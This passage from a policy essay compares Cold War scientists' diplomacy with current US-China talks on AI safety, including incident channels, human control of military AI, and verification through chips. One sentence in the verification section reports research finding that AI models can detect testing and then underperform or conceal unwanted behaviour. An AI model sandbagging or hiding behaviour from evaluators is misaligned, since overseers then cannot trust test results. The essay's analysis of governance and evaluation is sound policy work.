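The declaration doesn't define "reckless". Nearly every nuclear power would presumably say that its own use of AI was careful, so a treaty with this wording would prohibit very little until negotiators listed particular systems or functions. Unlike the scientists at Kitzbühel in 1958, the signatories did not say which of their proposals would be easiest to verify. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said its practical value would depend on governments turning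 its principles into rules.

Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling its pace. Nothing quite like this happened in the Cold War. Weapons designers sometimes argued for restraint, but when Andrei Sakharov did so in 1967, he wrote alone and in secret.

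### Private talks between Americans and Chinese

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, described its origins at a public event (Brookings 2025). The dialogue involves two countries and has lasted for years, so it resembles SADS more closely than IDAIS does.

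Chinese specialists have used such talks to look for limited agreements. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines both could accept. In its view, scholars and retired officers can discuss risks and crisis decisions when officials cannot, and can build a consensus that may eventually support official talks. Another Tsinghua CISS paper describes a more immediate danger, that one government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate attack by the other.

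### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI at the time of writing. The Geneva talks lapsed after Biden left office.

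The Trump administration at first took little interest in continuing the dialogue. The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a speaker who had urged the incoming team to do so and found them unenthusiastic. Officials told the newspaper that this changed in the spring of 2026 because both governments were alarmed by Mythos, a new model from Anthropic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

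In May Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. In September, when Xi visited the White House, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Yet according to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both leaders had agreed to use the American term.

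The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Two months later, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is more general. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed on something, but one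 side's spoken summary is poor evidence of the exact terms. The dispute over how many inspections Arthur Dean had mentioned in 1962 began in much the same way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether the scientists' proposals reached governments

Some official plans resemble what the scientists had asked for. In April 2026 the London participants called for tests of advanced models before release and for arrangements to share information between countries. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing models before release, and that he confirmed the plan for an incident channel.

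The dates are consistent with the scientists having influenced the talks, but the similarity between their proposals and the governments' is weak evidence of it. The London scientists described their proposals on testing as building on existing efforts, so officials could easily have got the idea elsewhere. The reported alarm over Mythos is enough to explain the talks. It also seems to have affected scientists and governments in the same weeks, which would make their proposals similar even if neither group had listened to the other.

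The Lima understanding of 2024, on human control over nuclear weapons, is a more promising case for a historian. The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had been running for five years by then, and a returning participant could have explained the idea to an official in a few minutes. But governments hardly needed a dialogue to think of such a simple idea. To show that the meetings mattered, a historian would need a dated memorandum that carried wording from a meeting to the officials who prepared the summit.

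Washington and Beijing mentioned no scientists' meeting in the sentences announcing their dialogue in September. Khrushchev, by contrast, told Kennedy in 1962 that he had heard of the black boxes from a Pugwash conference. The AI dialogues' influence on these agreements is therefore unproven. Officials' internal papers might provide proof, but they will probably stay closed for years.

### Access, repeated contact and a willing leader

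In the Cold War, it was mainly Soviet participants who had access to their country's leaders. Chinese participants today may have a similar advantage. Chinese government officials attended the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, and a news report quoted on Slashdot described their attendance as a sign of tacit endorsement. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus included staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. It is much harder to tell whether any Chinese participant can reach Xi as Yevgeny Velikhov could reach Gorbachev.

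Access on the American side depends heavily on who is president. Many of the Americans best qualified for Track II talks are former officials, and they lose much of their influence when the other party takes power. In 2025, for example, the Trump team was not interested in the advice, even though someone with access gave it to them directly. According to The Times, they became interested only after an AI company had alarmed them.

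Some scientists have met repeatedly through these dialogues. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Yao as a signatory of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and he also took part in Shanghai and London. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. But the participants in London had three days to discuss the subject, draft a statement and sign it, which left little time for anyone to be persuaded. Persuading Mikhail Millionshchikov took several years, and the SADS meetings, which probably helped most, produced no public statement.

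An official opening now exists too, but it is narrow. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Euronews summed up the two leaders' positions in its headline on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had taken further steps to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

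The closest Cold War parallel is therefore probably the failure to limit missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, when the United States also had a lead to protect. Washington and Beijing seem more likely to agree to warn each other of incidents or to keep weapons from terrorists, since neither step would weaken either country's position in the competition.

### Companies hold the knowledge

Governments built nuclear weapons and had employed most of the Pugwash physicists who understood them, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI systems. Henry Kissinger, who had attended Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, and the political scientist Graham Allison made this point in 2023. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise Kissinger and Allison's argument that companies competing for first place may give too little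 weight to national interests.

A dialogue without company scientists may lack the people who know most about the newest systems. The Singapore meetings and the Rome assembly both included company scientists. Companies could also adopt a safety measure without waiting for a treaty, whereas Soviet and American physicists had no authority to limit their countries' missiles. But companies compete even within one country, and one that delays a release alone may lose customers to its rivals. This is presumably why the scientists in London wanted legally binding thresholds.

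### Sharing safety methods could reveal secrets

American scientists could explain to Soviet colleagues why missile defence was dangerous without telling them how to build a better missile. In AI, advice about safety is harder to separate from advice about capability. For instance, a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen also shows its developer how to get the model to perform best at that task.

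Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China helps to explain when trust matters. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), sharing a complex safety technology requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which risks exposing sensitive information and so requires a high degree of trust. Scientists can explain a general principle in a lecture, but fitting a lock to another country's weapon would mean learning how the weapon works.

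Some Americans see such exposure as a benefit. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials argue talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so each side has a reason to send people who will listen more than they talk.

Hatz's review also includes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety research can increase the danger in a race, because developers who believe they have made a system safer may release it before it is mature. However, secrecy may not protect a country's lead for long. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also covers, notes that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the wartime bomb project despite its strict security. He expects rival AI teams to stay close behind for the same reason. If he is right, a country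 gives up less by sharing safety methods than its officials fear.

### Eight years would be too long

American scientists presented their case against ABMs at Udaipur in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. AI systems change much faster than missile defences did. According to the London statement, in two years leading models went from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on some laboratory planning and troubleshooting tasks. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that only a few companies have today could therefore spread to open-weight models, which cannot be recalled, long before negotiators finished a treaty on it.

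New nuclear tests undermined the 1958 Geneva monitoring system within months, and the Soviet government resisted revising it in 1959. An agreement on how to test AI models could become outdated just as quickly, so it would need regular revision. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal arms control on AI. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, by which countries reduce mistrust through openness instead of agreed limits.

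### What inspectors could count

AI lacks a verification method like the one Fujimoto and Benz describe from the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a device that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Trained people from either country could repeat the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard.

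An AI model is a file that people can copy, and the same model may write harmless software for one user and help another attack a hospital. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. The warhead on the *Slava* gave off the same gamma rays whether or not anyone was measuring them, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then perform worse than they could or conceal unwanted behaviour.

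Many proposals concentrate instead on advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Hatz compares controlling chips with controlling the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. By counting the chips in a data centre, inspectors could learn how much computing a country could do, but not what it was doing. If a treaty allowed each country 100,000 chips for training AI, and better software then doubled what each chip could achieve, those chips could do work that had previously required 200,000. SALT I had a similar defect, because it limited missile launchers but not warheads.

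Governments also have not agreed on what a limit would be for. The ABM Treaty rested on an argument about first strikes and retaliation that both sides eventually learned to use. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share a similar understanding of "AI stability". One candidate for that understanding is mutual assured AI malfunction, the theory that no country will try to gain dominance through AI if its rivals can sabotage the attempt. Its name and logic come from American nuclear strategy. Chinese specialists might find it as strange as Millionshchikov found the case against ABMs, which is a reason to discuss it privately first.

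### Arguments over a Pugwash for AI

In July 2023, Slaughter and Chehade (2023) proposed a new Pugwash movement in which scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent would agree on a framework for governing AI. In 2024, the signatories of the Beijing statement wrote that international coordination during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". According to Pugwash, its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, told the 2026 Rome assembly that humanity stood at another historic crossroads.

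The Cold War record supports only part of this. Coordination between scientists probably influenced some agreements, but nobody has shown that it prevented a nuclear war. A gathering on the scale that Slaughter and Chehade describe would resemble the large Pugwash conferences, which were better at public statements than at changing minds. The evidence is stronger for small groups that met repeatedly, could discuss technical questions in detail and included people with access to their governments.

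Other writers think nuclear history is a misleading guide to AI. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI, lists these writers' objections. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private organisations develop much of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it may show that a policy would fail. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy partly because the plan seemed to preserve American dominance. China could likewise object to an AI proposal that locked in an American lead.

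These objections are much stronger against copying nuclear treaties than against copying Pugwash. Scientists in rival countries can correct each other's assumptions, or warn that a government has misunderstood something, whatever the technology. The comparison is weaker when the scientists need to prove something to officials, as they did with seismometers in Kazakhstan, because AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent instrument.

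The Pugwash workshops on chemical weapons may be a better model for AI safety dialogues than those on missiles. Like talks on AI, they dealt with civilian technology and companies with trade secrets to protect, and specialists tried out inspections at working factories. AI companies could try something similar by letting Chinese and American researchers run the same tests on old models, whose secrets matter less, and compare results. The United States made a comparable offer with outdated bombs in 1960, but the Soviet Union would not contribute any of its own.
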